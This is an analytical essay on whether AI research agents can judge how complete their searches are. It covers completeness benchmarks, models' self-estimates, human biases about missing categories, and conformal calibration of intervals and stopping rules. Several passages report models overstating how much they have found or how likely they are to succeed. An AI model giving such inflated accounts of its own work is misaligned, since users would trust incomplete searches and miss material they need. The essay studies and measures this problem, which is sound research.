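For 24 of the questions, Huang and colleagues applied the same check to everything that seven models had retrieved, and then to their reports. Of the facts fully covered in the retrieved material, 47.0% were no longer fully covered in the report. Four of the models show how differently this can go:

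| Model | Breadth of retrieved material | Breadth of report | Retrieved facts kept in report |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.2 | 55.0% | 45.7% | 52.0% |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 52.9% | 33.8% | 36.4% |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 49.4% | 44.4% | 65.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 43.7% | 30.0% | 50.7% |

Qwen3.7 Plus retrieved slightly more broadly than Qwen3.8 Max but then dropped nearly two-thirds of the facts it had found, so its search looks much narrower than Qwen3.8 Max's if judged by the reports alone. Both models were much more likely to drop facts far from the main topic. Qwen3.8 Max kept 88% of the facts one link away from the root article but only 46% of those three links away, and Qwen3.7 Plus kept 66% and 16%.

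Agents are sometimes right to drop a fact, because a report that included everything would be hard to read. Length explains part of the loss. Qwen3.8 Max had been writing reports of about 2,250 words, and when Huang and colleagues asked for about 1,200, its overall coverage fell from 49.1% to 43.3%. But Qwen3.7 Plus, given the same instruction, wrote longer reports than before and covered slightly less.

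If a report contains only what the search retrieved, its completeness ratio is the share of relevant items retrieved multiplied by the share of those that the report keeps. Suppose a topic has 100 relevant facts, the agent retrieves 60, and its report keeps 53% of those, or about 32. Of the 68 missing facts, the agent never found 40 and dropped 28. If a user asked for the dropped facts, the agent could list them by comparing the report with its notes, but it has no record of the other 40. An estimate of completeness therefore has to specify whether it refers to the search or to the report.

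### Is the known total everything?

The main objection to these tests is that their totals differ from the ones users care about. A Wikipedia article leaves out most of what people have written on its topic, and a survey covers only the papers its authors chose. The total is still correct within the test, because the hidden document or list defines what the agent is supposed to find. These omissions matter when someone uses the score to judge how much an agent finds on a topic in general.

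An incomplete list can still give the right score if it is a random sample of the relevant papers. Suppose 200 relevant papers exist and an agent has found 40, or 20%. If a tester knows only a random 50 of the 200, the agent will have found about 10 of those, which is also 20%. But surveys and encyclopedia articles are not random samples. They tend to include prominent work, which is also the easiest for an agent to find. If the agent has found 25 of the tester's 50 papers, it scores 50%, even though it has missed 160 of the 200. The 20% from the STAIRS study is an upper limit for a similar reason.

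A survey's choice of citations can also make an agent look worse than it is. The survey may cite one paper as an example when five others would have done as well, and an agent that returns one of those five gets no credit and loses precision. TaxoBench scores would be easier to interpret if a second group of experts had drawn up their own list for each topic. If two experts each chose 53 papers and had 30 in common, each would score only 57% against the other, and an agent's 21% would look less poor compared with 57% than with 100%. Zhang and colleagues compared agents with people, but they gave the people the papers in advance and asked them to do the sorting, so the comparison doesn't show which papers a second expert would have picked.

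Reference collections can include information that few users would miss. When the user asked about the history of roguelikes, the report by OpenAI's agent lost credit for not mentioning that programs can generate very large game worlds from predefined seed values. That fact is in the tree because a chain of Wikipedia links leads from roguelikes to an early game, then to procedural generation, then to random seeds.

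Huang and colleagues tested how much their scores depend on which model builds the reference. Claude Opus 4.8 had selected the links and written the questions and facts for the original version, so they had Kimi K2.6 build a second version from the same starting articles. On ten questions, the average overall coverage of four agents fell from about 50% to 34%. The agents had to answer new questions, which may explain part of the drop. The agents' ranking stayed the same, with Claude Opus 5 first, but its lead shrank.

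That result is fairly reassuring for ranking agents, but much less so for completeness estimates, which have to match the actual level of coverage. An agent that estimated its coverage at 50% would have been about right on the first version and 16 points too high on the second, with no change in its ability to search or to judge its own work.

OpenAI's o3-based agent appears in three of the tests, and its results differ just as widely. It found all the right answers to 56% of the DeepSearchQA questions, covered 49% overall in DRBench Pro, and recovered 21% of the papers in TaxoBench. These are different measures, so the scores cannot be compared across tests, and no single figure describes how complete the agent's searches are.

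The tests also favour popular subjects. Kim and colleagues took frequent links as a sign of quality, so half of the Wikipedia articles in SeekerGym have at least 494 links from other articles, compared with a median of 5 for Wikipedia as a whole. The surveys in TaxoBench average 354 citations. Neither test measures how well agents do on a neglected topic with no standard account, where a user would have the most trouble noticing a gap.

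SeekerGym's totals are also too predictable, which is a weakness when an agent has to estimate its own completeness. Half of the Wikipedia articles have between 39 and 54 passages, so an agent that has retrieved 23 passages could divide by the typical 46 and answer "50%" without reading any of them. For those articles, the true figure would be between 43% and 59%, so the answer would be off by no more than 9 percentage points. This method would not work for someone who has found 40 papers on a new topic, because nothing keeps the number of papers on a topic near a typical value the way editorial habits do for the length of an article.

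## Asking an agent how much it has found

The simplest way to estimate completeness is to ask the agent. Kim and colleagues did this with the six models in SeekerGym, in an experiment separate from the searches. They gave each model the topic of a hidden document, its abstract and some of its passages, each labelled with its section. They told the model how many passages it had, but not how many the document contained, and asked it to rate its completeness from 0 to 1, where 0 meant it had essentially none of the passages, 0.5 about half, and 1 all or almost all.

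Suppose a model receives 12 passages from an article that has 46. The right answer is 12/46, or 0.26. The 12 is given, so the hard part is estimating the length of the whole article.

### Random passages instead of real searches

Kim and colleagues selected these passages rather than having the models find them. For each Wikipedia article, they divided the possible numbers of missing passages into groups of ten (0 to 9, 10 to 19 and so on), picked one number from each group and removed that many passages at random. For example, an article with 46 passages gives five subsets, which might lack 7, 15, 22, 38 and 43 passages and so have true completeness ratios of 85%, 67%, 52%, 17% and 7%. Because the surveys are longer, they used groups of 15 for those. This produced 595 subsets from Wikipedia and 578 from the surveys.

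Kim and colleagues had several reasons for not using real searches. If each model had judged its own search, the models would have faced different questions, and one might have scored well because its case was easy. Real searches also tend to find the easy passages and then stall, so the cases would have fallen within a narrow range of completeness. Finally, their method for turning estimates into intervals requires interchangeable cases, and the stages of a search are not interchangeable because each builds on the one before.

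The drawback is that a random subset has gaps scattered throughout the document, while a real search is more likely to leave out a whole subject. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that results from random subsets may not carry over to real searches. Agents could do better or worse in real searches. A random subset often breaks off in the middle of an explanation, which a careful reader can notice, but a search that missed a subject entirely gives the reader no such sign.

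### Four models did worse than a constant guess

Kim and colleagues scored the estimates with R², which compares a model's errors with the errors of someone who gives the average every time. If *cᵢ* is the true completeness ratio of subset *i*, *ĉᵢ* is the model's estimate and *c̄* is the average true ratio, then

R² = 1 − Σ(*cᵢ* − *ĉᵢ*)² / Σ(*cᵢ* − *c̄*)².

Perfect estimates score 1 and a constant guess of the average scores 0. A negative score means the model did worse than the constant guess.

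If three subsets have true ratios of 20%, 50% and 80%, estimates of 30%, 50% and 70% give an R² of 0.89. Estimates of 60%, 80% and 95% give an R² of −0.51, even though they rank the subsets correctly. A negative R² therefore doesn't prove that a model's estimates are uninformative, because they may rise and fall with the true ratios but be consistently too high.

The last column of this table converts the Wikipedia scores into typical errors (root mean square errors), using the square root of 1 − R²:

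| Model | R², Wikipedia | R², surveys | Typical error on Wikipedia, relative to the constant guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-120b | 0.43 | 0.45 | 24% smaller |
| GPT-oss-20b | 0.08 | 0.04 | 4% smaller |
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.13 | −0.21 | 6% larger |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B | −0.38 | −0.35 | 17% larger |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.53 | −0.43 | 24% larger |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | −1.55 | −1.41 | 60% larger |

The subsets covered the range from 0 to 1 almost evenly, so answering "50%" every time would have scored about zero. Four of the six models did worse than that on both collections.

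Even GPT-oss-120b was not very accurate. If the true ratios were spread evenly, its typical error was about 22 percentage points. Suppose an agent has found 40 of 80 relevant papers, a true ratio of 50%. With an error of 22 points, it would report either 28% or 72%. A user would conclude that 103 papers are missing in the first case and 16 in the second, when the true number is 40.

Dividing the number of passages in hand by 46, the typical length of an article in passages, might have beaten every model on Wikipedia. If article lengths roughly follow a bell curve, this rule would have an R² of about 0.8. The comparison is a little unfair because Kim and colleagues did not tell the models the typical length, but it suggests that the models made poor use of the passage count they did have.

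Models that found more did not necessarily give better estimates of how much they had found. Gemini-2.0-Flash found the most in the surveys and gave the worst estimates, while GPT-oss-120b found less and gave the best. Kim and colleagues conclude that larger reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, need the least correction. The two GPT-oss models fit that conclusion, but Qwen3-235B, a larger reasoning model than either, gave worse estimates than GPT-4o-mini, which is not a reasoning model.

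### How the errors differ between models

All six models overestimated how much they had found when they had almost nothing. This is partly unavoidable, because a model with 3% of an article can guess at most 3 points too low but up to 97 points too high. If it is unsure, its guess will probably be too high. For the same reason, an unsure model will tend to guess too low when almost nothing is missing. GPT-4o-mini fits this pattern, as it rarely reported that a collection was nearly complete, even when it was.

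This kind of uncertainty cannot explain why Gemini-2.0-Flash often reported that it had found nearly everything when it had found very little. Qwen3-235B correctly identified nearly complete collections but gave estimates that were too high for collections in the middle of the range. The two GPT-oss models gave the most accurate estimates.

How much a user can learn from an agent's estimate depends on the model. If an agent like Gemini-2.0-Flash has found 40 papers and reports "95%", the true figure could be almost anything. A high estimate from an agent like Qwen3-235B would at least make it less likely that the search has missed nearly everything, though it might be only half complete. A middling estimate from an agent like GPT-4o-mini could come from a search that has found everything. A user who knew that a model always overestimates or always underestimates could adjust for that, but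 no adjustment can distinguish a more complete search from a less complete one if both receive the same estimate.

### What newer models might do

All six models are small or old by late-2026 standards, and stronger agents might judge completeness much better. Recent work on the related question of whether agents can predict their own success gives some reason for caution about assuming so.

*Blind Spots* (2026) asked models to estimate their chance of completing command-line tasks from the descriptions alone, using two sets of tasks, one harder than the other. Every model was overconfident on both sets. GLM-5.2 was the least overconfident, predicting success rates 13 and 15 percentage points too high. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, was off by 38 and 41 points. All the models lowered their predictions on the harder set, so they evidently had some sense of which tasks were harder, but their actual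 success rates fell further.

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, asked agents to estimate their chance of success before, during and after a task. Some agents predicted a 77% chance of success but succeeded 22% of the time. Estimates made before starting tended to distinguish successes from failures better than a standard review of the finished work, even though the agents had less information then. The differences were not always statistically significant.

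An agent's chance of success is different from its completeness ratio, because an agent may correctly predict that it will write an acceptable report without knowing how many papers the report leaves out. But both estimates require an agent to judge its own work without seeing the answer, and the errors that these two papers report would mostly lead a user to trust a search too much.

### Why part of a topic may look like all of it

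SeekerGym measures the errors but doesn't reveal their causes, so the explanations here are hypotheses.

A model may be judging whether its material fits together instead of how much is missing. If 12 passages agree with the abstract and with each other, nothing in them suggests that another 34 exist. This could also explain why the agents tested by Kaddour and colleagues gained so little from reviewing their own work, since finished work may look convincing whether or not it is right. A simple test would be to give a model 12 consecutive passages from an article and then 12 scattered ones. If the model goes by coherence, the consecutive passages should lead to a higher estimate of how much it has found. Kim and colleagues used only scattered passages, so their results can't confirm or rule out this explanation.

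Another possibility is that models count subjects instead of passages. Suppose an article has 8 sections, each with 6 passages on one subject. A random 12 of its 48 passages make up 25% of the article, but on average they come from 6.7 of the 8 sections. A model that counted sections would estimate that it had found about 84% of the article. With 24 passages, it would estimate 99% when the true share is 50%. Its error would be large when the true share is in the middle of the range and disappear near the top. Qwen3-235B's error follows a similar pattern, which is some evidence for this explanation, but other causes could produce the same pattern.

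A model may also give too little weight to subjects that nobody has mentioned. The evidence for this comes from experiments on people, and SeekerGym provides no direct evidence of it. It probably matters little in SeekerGym at most levels of completeness, because a random quarter of an article already touches most of its sections. It could matter much more in a real search, which can miss a subject entirely.

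### Causes left off a diagram

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, studied how people judge a list of causes when some are missing. A fault tree is a diagram that engineers use to organise the ways something can go wrong. The study's tree covered reasons a car fails to start. It had six main branches (the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, the engine and mischief) and a seventh for "all other problems".

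One group of college students saw the whole diagram, and two other groups each saw a version with three of the six branches removed. The instructions warned that the categories probably did not cover every possibility. The students then estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged under each heading, including "all other problems".

Students with a shortened diagram should have moved the missing causes into "all other problems". The amount due there is what students with the full diagram gave to the three missing branches and "all other problems" combined. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, give the results, along with those of professional mechanics who did the same task:

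| Group | Branches shown | Given to "all other problems" | Amount due |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| 26 students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| 16 mechanics | Battery, fuel, engine | 21.5% | 44.1% |

These answers are implicit estimates of completeness. The first group attributed 14% of failures to causes outside the three branches it saw, and so 86% to those branches. Students who had seen the full diagram attributed 53% to the same three branches. In a second study, people who saw a shortened diagram also judged a starting failure of any kind to be less likely.

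The mechanics averaged about 15 years of experience, so their results also test whether knowledge helps. Slovic and colleagues describe them as almost as insensitive to missing branches as ordinary people. That seems slightly harsh, because they gave "all other problems" about half of what it was due, compared with 30% for students with the same diagram. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* likewise found that people who knew more about a subject were less biased by missing branches but still did not adjust fully. If language models behave similarly, a more knowledgeable model's estimates of how much it has found would be better but still too high.

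The "amount due" may not be accurate. It comes from other people's judgments rather than repair records, and those people may have assigned too much to a branch because they saw its name. Some students may also have interpreted the remaining headings broadly. For example, someone who saw no branch for the starting system could reasonably have put a bad connection under "battery". Part of the gap may therefore reflect how people sorted the causes rather than which causes they forgot.

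### Why naming a possibility makes it seem likelier

Tversky and Koehler's *Support Theory* (1994) proposes a general explanation for such results: people assign probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves, so two descriptions of the same event can receive different probabilities. In an example from that research, given in Hill's *Cognition in the woods* (2012), people judged death from "heart disease, cancer, or other natural causes" to be more likely than death from a natural cause, although the two are identical.

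In the theory, each description has a certain amount of support, *s*, which reflects how strong the case for it seems. The judged probability of a hypothesis A against its alternative Ā is

P(A, Ā) = *s*(A) / (*s*(A) + *s*(Ā)).

Spelling out a description, which psychologists call unpacking, tends to increase its support. For example, an agent might be judging whether a particular relevant paper is among those it has found. If "among the papers found" has a support of 8 and "somewhere else" has a support of 2, the judged probability is 8/10, or 80%. Unpacking "somewhere else" into "in a foreign-language journal, in an older archive or under a different technical name" might give the three possibilities supports of 2, 1.5 and 1.5. Their total is 5, so the probability falls to 8/13, or 62%, even though the agent has learned nothing new about its search.

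Hill tested this on people trained to make a similar judgment. Search-and-rescue planners divide a map into segments and estimate the chance that a lost person is in each one, as well as the chance that the person is outside all of them. Hill reports that the most common reason for a long delay in finding someone is that the person had left the search area and the planners did not extend the search soon enough.

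He gave 32 trained planners a fictional case about a missing deer hunter. On average, they first put the chance that the hunter had left the search area at 17%. Half of them then estimated how likely the hunter was to have left by each of five routes, and the other half estimated how likely he was to be in each of five segments of the area. When they judged the whole case again, the planners who had considered the routes raised their estimate of the chance that he had left from 19% to 22%, and those who had considered the segments lowered theirs from 16% to 14%.

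The difference between the groups was statistically significant but small, and only 11 of the 32 planners showed the effect. The case was fictional, so we can't tell which estimates were better. If the effect extends to language models, the SeekerGym prompt would tend to raise their estimates, because a model that reads through every passage it has, section by section, is like a planner who considers only the segments inside the search area.

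### Asking in other ways

Kim and colleagues tested a single wording, which asks for the fraction directly. They note that SeekerGym can accommodate other methods of estimation. Related experiments suggest some worth trying:

| What the agent must give | Example | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A fraction | "I have found 70%." | Kim and colleagues, on six models |
| A total | "About 57 papers exist." | *Support Theory*, on people |
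| A list of gaps, then a number | "I have nothing on side effects or on children, so 55%." | Kaddour and colleagues, on agents looking for bugs; Hill, on people |
| A total before searching | "I expect about 100 papers." | Kaddour and colleagues, on agents predicting success |

Asking an agent for the total number of relevant papers, rather than the percentage it has found, gives an estimate that later searching can disprove. An agent that estimates a total of 57 is wrong once it finds a 58th paper. But an agent that reports 70% after finding 40 papers can report 70% again after 60, and the user may not notice that the implied total has risen from 57 to 86. Asking for a total may also prompt a model to use what it knows about how large such collections usually are, which the models in SeekerGym seem not to have done.

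Studies of people give this wording only modest support. *Support Theory* reports that people's separate judgments of the parts of an event add up to more than their judgment of the whole, and that this inconsistency is weaker for frequencies than for probabilities. A question about numbers of papers is closer to a frequency judgment. However, the students in the fault-tree study also judged frequencies, dividing 100 starting failures among the headings, and they still assigned too few to the missing causes.

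Asking an agent to list gaps before it gives a number is the most direct response to the problem of unnamed subjects. Kaddour and colleagues similarly told agents to look for bugs in their work instead of asking whether it was correct, and this gave the best-calibrated estimates of any wording they tried. But a bug is in the work the agent is examining, while an agent listing missing papers has to rely on its memory of the topic.

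That memory can be one-sided even in recent models. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models, without access to any documents, on 1,094 obscure questions on which sources disagree, such as whether Mother Teresa was born on 26 or 27 August 1910. The best model, Kimi-K3, gave both accounts on 52.4% of the questions, only one on 45.3%, and neither on 2.4%. Models gave complete answers more often when the less common account appeared in more documents. This suggests that a list of gaps written from memory will tend to omit the rarer material, which a search is also likely to miss. However, a model may know an account that it doesn't write down, and Pan and colleagues did not ask the models to estimate how complete their answers were.

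Listing gaps can also make an agent underestimate how much it has found, if nobody has written about some of the subtopics it names. Although unpacking a category is expected to make it seem more likely, naming unusual examples had the opposite effect on people in some experiments. An agent that listed only obscure gaps might therefore conclude that it had missed very little.

Asking the agent to estimate how many papers are in each gap could reduce these problems. Suppose an agent has found 25 papers on whether a drug works and 15 on dosage, but none of the 10 it expects on side effects or the 10 it expects on use in children. The implied total is 60, so the completeness estimate is 40/60, or 67%. A user can see which guess affects the estimate most and check it, for example by searching for papers on side effects. This estimate assumes that the agent has found every paper on whether the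 drug works and on dosage, so the agent should also say how many it expects to be missing there.

An agent could also estimate the total number of relevant papers before it starts searching, so that having found a lot of papers can't sway the estimate. Kaddour and colleagues' results on early predictions make this worth testing. The drawback is that the agent can't use anything it learns from the search. If it expects 100 papers and finds 140, it has to revise the total, and the new estimate is subject to the same influences as any other made after searching.

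All of these wordings produce a single number, but a user also needs to know how far off that number might be. The user could ask for a range, but people are bad at giving one. Slovic and colleagues report that when people set bounds that should contain the true value 98% of the time, 20% to 50% of true values fall outside them. Experts can do badly too. In one study, seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could rise before its clay foundation failed. Each gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the answer, but none of the seven ranges contained it. Kim and colleagues did not ask their models for ranges, so SeekerGym provides no evidence on whether language models do better.

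## Correcting the agent's estimate with cases where the truth is known

Kim and colleagues calculated ranges from their models' errors rather than asking the models for ranges. Their method, *conformal calibration*, sets the width of a range using the errors an agent made on cases where completeness is known. If those cases meet one condition, the method guarantees how often the ranges will contain the true value, however bad the agent's estimates are.

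### Nineteen test cases

Suppose a tester wants 90% prediction intervals and has 19 searches with known completeness ratios.

1. The tester asks the agent to estimate its completeness in each of the 19 cases.
2. For each case, the tester records the absolute error, which is the distance between the estimate and the true ratio. If a search is 55% complete, estimates of 70% and 40% both have an error of 15 percentage points.
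3. The tester sorts the errors from smallest to largest. Say they are 2, 3, 5, 6, 8, 9, 11, 12, 14, 15, 17, 19, 21, 23, 26, 28, 31, 36 and 44 points.
4. The 18th smallest error, 36 points, becomes the half-width.
5. For each new search, the interval runs from 36 points below the agent's estimate to 36 points above it, cut off at 0% and 100%.

If the agent then finds 40 papers on a new topic and estimates that it has found 60% of the relevant ones, the interval is 24% to 96%, which corresponds to between 2 and 127 missing papers.

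The 18th error gives a 90% interval if the new search is the same kind of case as the other 19. Its unknown error is then equally likely to take any of the 20 places when all the errors are ranked from smallest to largest. The interval contains the true ratio whenever the new error takes one of the first 18 places, which has a probability of 18/20, or 90%. *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) includes this proof for any number of cases. With *n* cases and a permitted miss rate of α, the tester takes the error ranked (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. A 90% interval needs at least nine cases, and with nine the half-width is the largest error. With eight, the rank would be ninth, but there are only eight errors, so the only safe interval is 0% to 100%.

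The proof doesn't depend on how the agent arrives at its estimates, so poor estimates widen the intervals but don't break the guarantee. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) points out that the guarantee holds even if the estimates are random noise, though the resulting intervals are useless.

### How wide the intervals were

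Kim and colleagues split their random subsets of passages in half, calibrated each model on one half and tested the intervals on the other. For Wikipedia, they had 297 calibration subsets, so the interval's half-width was the 269th smallest error. They repeated this with different random splits and averaged the results.

They also proposed a rule for stopping a search. If *ĉ* is the agent's estimate, *q̂* is the half-width and δ is the completeness the user wants, the agent stops once

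*ĉ* − *q̂* ≥ δ.

An estimate cannot exceed 1, so the rule can never certify more than 1 − *q̂*. Kim and colleagues did not report that limit, but it follows from their half-widths by subtraction:

| Model | Half-width, Wikipedia | Half-width, surveys | Most the rule can certify, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-120b | 0.378 | 0.367 | 62% |
| GPT-oss-20b | 0.462 | 0.477 | 54% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.514 | 0.525 | 49% |
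| Qwen3-235B | 0.560 | 0.557 | 44% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B | 0.573 | 0.560 | 43% |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 0.742 | 0.724 | 26% |

Even for the best model, a recall estimate of 0.60 gives an interval of about 0.22 to 0.98. With that estimate, an agent that had found 40 relevant papers could be missing between 1 and 142 others.

The rule certifies 62% only if GPT-oss-120b reports that it has found everything. The STAIRS lawyers wanted 75%, and with that target none of the six models could ever stop before its query budget ran out. Kim and colleagues conclude that calibration turns the models' estimates into "usable stopping signals", which may be true for a user who is content with half of the material but not for one who needs nearly all of it.

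A blog post by Curation Labs, where two of SeekerGym's authors work, gives the hypothetical example of an agent reporting that it has found "between 35% and 55% of what is relevant, with 90% confidence". That interval has a half-width of 0.10. With the best half-width measured on Wikipedia, the interval around the same 45% estimate would be 7% to 83%.

Guessing 0.5 every time would again give a useful baseline. The true ratios in the test were spread almost evenly from 0 to 1, so the errors would be spread almost evenly from 0 to 0.5, and the 90% half-width would be about 0.45. GPT-oss-20b did about as well as this baseline, and the four models below it in the table did clearly worse. Only GPT-oss-120b clearly beat it, by about 16%.

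This comparison is a little unfair to models that tend to report high numbers. An agent that always answered "100%" would have a half-width of 0.90, twice that of the constant guess of 0.5. But once cut off at 100%, its interval would run from 10% to 100%, which is as wide as the constant guess's interval of 5% to 95%. The half-width therefore includes consistent bias that a user could correct, as well as scatter that can't be removed. Gemini-2.0-Flash's half-width of 0.742 probably includes a good deal of both.

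### What the 90% applies to

The guarantee holds on average over many cases of the same kind as the calibration cases. Angelopoulos and Bates give an example with two groups that make up 90% and 10% of the population. If the intervals always contain the true value for the first group and never for the second, they are right 90% of the time overall. For a search agent, the first group might be well-documented topics and the second obscure ones. Users who ask about obscure topics would then get 90% intervals that never contain the true value.

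SeekerGym's results show how this could happen. When Gemini-2.0-Flash ran its own searches, it found 60% of the passages in articles about cars and 17% of those in biomedical articles. If it had estimated its completeness at 95% for both, its interval would be 21% to 100%, which contains the 60% for cars but not the 17% for biomedicine. The model did not estimate its completeness on these searches, but 95% would be consistent with its estimates on the random subsets.

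A 90% guarantee for every topic separately would be better, but *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) reviews proofs that no method can provide this without assumptions about how the data arise. Similarly, in the earlier result on judging coverage from retrieved items alone, a bound that must hold in every possible world was too loose to use.

Intervals that are right 90% of the time overall can be wrong much more often for high estimates, which are the ones a user acts on. Suppose 1,000 searches produce 100 intervals that miss the true value, and 100 of the searches have estimates above 95%. Sixty of the misses could be among those 100 searches, and their intervals would then be right only 40% of the time. The stopping rule would select these searches because their estimates are high. If the user fixes a cut-off in advance, one remedy is to calibrate only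 on cases with estimates above it, though that requires enough such cases. *Confidence on the Focal* (2024) develops intervals whose guarantee holds among the selected cases even when the selection rule depends on the data.

The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets. A tester who happens to draw 19 easy cases will get a half-width that is too small, so every later interval will be too narrow. Angelopoulos and Bates give the distribution of the resulting long-run coverage. For 19 cases at 90%, it is a Beta(18, 2) distribution, with a mean of 90% but about an 8% chance of coverage below 80%. They recommend around 1,000 calibration cases, which typically keeps coverage between 88% and 92%, but SeekerGym has only 200 documents in total.

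### Random subsets and real searches

The new case must be of the same kind as the calibration cases. More precisely, they must be *exchangeable*, which means that every ordering of the calibration cases and the new case is equally likely. Kim and colleagues met this condition by dividing a single pool of subsets at random. All six models reached the target of 90% coverage, but a model that answered 0.5 every time would have reached it too. The result confirms that the calculation works as the theory predicts, but it isn't evidence that the intervals would hold for cases from outside the pool.

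Each Wikipedia article supplied about five subsets, and Kim and colleagues appear to have divided the subsets between calibration and test sets without keeping those from one article together. If so, a model's errors on an article could help set the interval for another subset of the same article. A user's topic, however, will not have appeared in the calibration set. *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (2023) provides a method that can treat each article as a group and give intervals for a case from a new group, as long as the groups are exchangeable. A tester could also take one subset per article, which would leave 120 cases.

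The larger difference is that real searches, unlike random subsets, find the easy passages first. Kim and colleagues leave open whether the intervals would hold for real searches, where the errors could be larger or smaller. Suppose an agent has found 12 of an article's 48 passages, all from two of its eight sections. An agent that judges by the number of subjects covered would do better here than on a random subset, because two of eight sections is 25%, which is also the share of passages found. An agent that judges by how well its material fits together would probably do worse, because 12 passages on two subjects read like a finished piece.

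Statisticians have worked out how much coverage a violation of exchangeability can cost. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) introduced the bound, and *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) restates it as

coverage ≥ 1 − α − Σᵢ *w̃ᵢdᵢ*.

Here *dᵢ* measures how much the joint distribution of the data changes when calibration case *i* and the new case are swapped. It is 0 if the swap changes nothing and 1 if the distributions before and after the swap do not overlap. The tester gives each calibration case a weight *wᵢ* between 0 and 1, and *w̃ᵢ* is that weight divided by one plus the sum of all the weights. The half-width is the smallest error for which the *w̃ᵢ* of all cases with errors no larger than it add up to at least 1 − α. Setting every weight to 1 gives the ordinary method.

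Suppose a tester has 20 calibration searches on topics close to the user's, with *d* = 0.05, and 20 on distant topics, with *d* = 0.4. If every search has a weight of 1, the loss could be as much as (20 × 0.05 + 20 × 0.4)/41, or 22 percentage points, so the 90% intervals might be right only 68% of the time. Reducing the weight of each distant search to 0.25 cuts the possible loss to 3/26, or about 12 points. The tester has to choose the weights before seeing the errors.

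For SeekerGym, nobody has measured the distance *d* between random subsets and real searches. If the two are easy to tell apart, *d* is close to 1 and the bound guarantees nothing. Coverage may still be adequate, since the bound describes the worst case, but only a test on real searches could show that.

### Checking after every step

The 90% guarantee applies to one estimate, chosen without regard to its value, but the stopping rule checks the agent's estimate before every round of queries, up to ten times. If the lower end of the interval had a 10% chance of being too high at each check, and the checks were independent, the chance of at least one such error in ten checks would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. The real figure would probably be lower, because the agent is mostly rereading the same passages and so its successive estimates are not independent. But the rule ends the search at the first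 estimate that is high enough, and an overestimate is more likely to pass than an accurate one.

*Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) calls this an optional-stopping problem, which arises whenever someone keeps checking a result and stops when it looks right. Lin and colleagues note that calibrating each of an agent's steps does not guarantee that the whole run is calibrated, since each step depends on earlier ones. Kim and colleagues tested the estimates only on fixed subsets and never ran the stopping rule in a live search, where they acknowledge that errors may compound.

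A tester can make the correction hold whenever the agent stops by calibrating on whole searches. For each of 19 complete searches, the tester records the largest overestimate at any step, then takes the 18th smallest of these 19 numbers. Subtracting that number from every estimate in a new search gives lower bounds that have a 90% chance of all being correct. The margin is wider than one calibrated on a single step, because the largest overestimate in a search is at least as large as the overestimate at any one step.

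Robotics researchers already use bands of this kind. In *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (2026), a robot halts when its predicted chance of failure rises above a limit that varies over time. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) describes similar failure alarms, with limits set from each run's largest deviation. Both methods guarantee a maximum rate of false alarms on successful runs, but they depend on exchangeability, which, according to *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, holds only approximately for tasks outside the calibration set.

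### Narrower intervals

Kim and colleagues tested one version of conformal calibration, which uses the same half-width on both sides of the raw estimate and for every document. Several established or straightforward techniques could make the intervals more useful, but the SeekerGym experiments did not include any of them.

The easiest option is to drop the upper end of the range. A user deciding whether to stop needs to know only that completeness is above some level, so underestimates do no harm. The tester subtracts the true ratio from the estimate, which makes overestimates positive and underestimates negative, and ranks these signed errors instead of their absolute sizes. In the example with 19 cases, suppose the 44-point and 28-point errors were overestimates, while the 36-point and 31-point errors were underestimates. The 18th smallest signed error is then 28, and an estimate of 60%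 gives "at least 32%" instead of "24% to 96%". *JANET* (2024) extends such one-sided bounds to all the steps of a sequence at once.

A user who wants both a lower and an upper bound can set each from its own tail of the signed errors, as *Conformal Multi-Target Hyperrectangles* (2024) describes. *On Optimal Data Splitting for Split Conformal Prediction* (2026) finds that intervals with unequal sides are often better than those with equal sides. Unequal sides should suit a model like Gemini-2.0-Flash, whose errors are mostly overestimates. But with 5% allowed in each tail, 19 cases are barely enough, because each bound then depends on the single largest error in its direction.

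Another option is to correct the estimates before calculating the interval. The tester fits a curve from stated to true completeness on one set of cases, then uses another set to calculate the interval around the corrected estimates. If searches that an agent rates at 95% are 60% complete on average, the curve turns 95% into 60%. This removes consistent bias, but true completeness still varies among cases with the same estimate. In SeekerGym, the correction should bring even the weakest models down to a half-width of about 0.45, since the curve could return 0.5 for every estimate. Any further reduction depends on the size of the remaining variation, which Kim and colleagues show in charts but do not summarise in a number.

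The tester could also use facts other than the agent's opinion in this correction. For instance, dividing the number of passages by 46 would give a half-width of roughly 0.25 on Wikipedia if article lengths follow a bell curve. That is much narrower than any model's half-width, but the rule would not work for a user's topic.

The interval's width can also vary from case to case. Angelopoulos and Bates describe a version that divides each calibration error by a measure of uncertainty, *u*, uses the results to set a multiplier, and multiplies that by the new case's *u* to get the half-width. For a search agent, *u* could be the spread of its answers when it estimates its completeness several times. If the multiplier is 2, a topic with a spread of 5 points gets an interval of ±10 points, and one with a spread of 15 points gets ±30. This helps only if the agent's answers vary more on the topics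 it misjudges. An agent that gives nearly the same wrong estimate each time would get a narrow interval despite its error.

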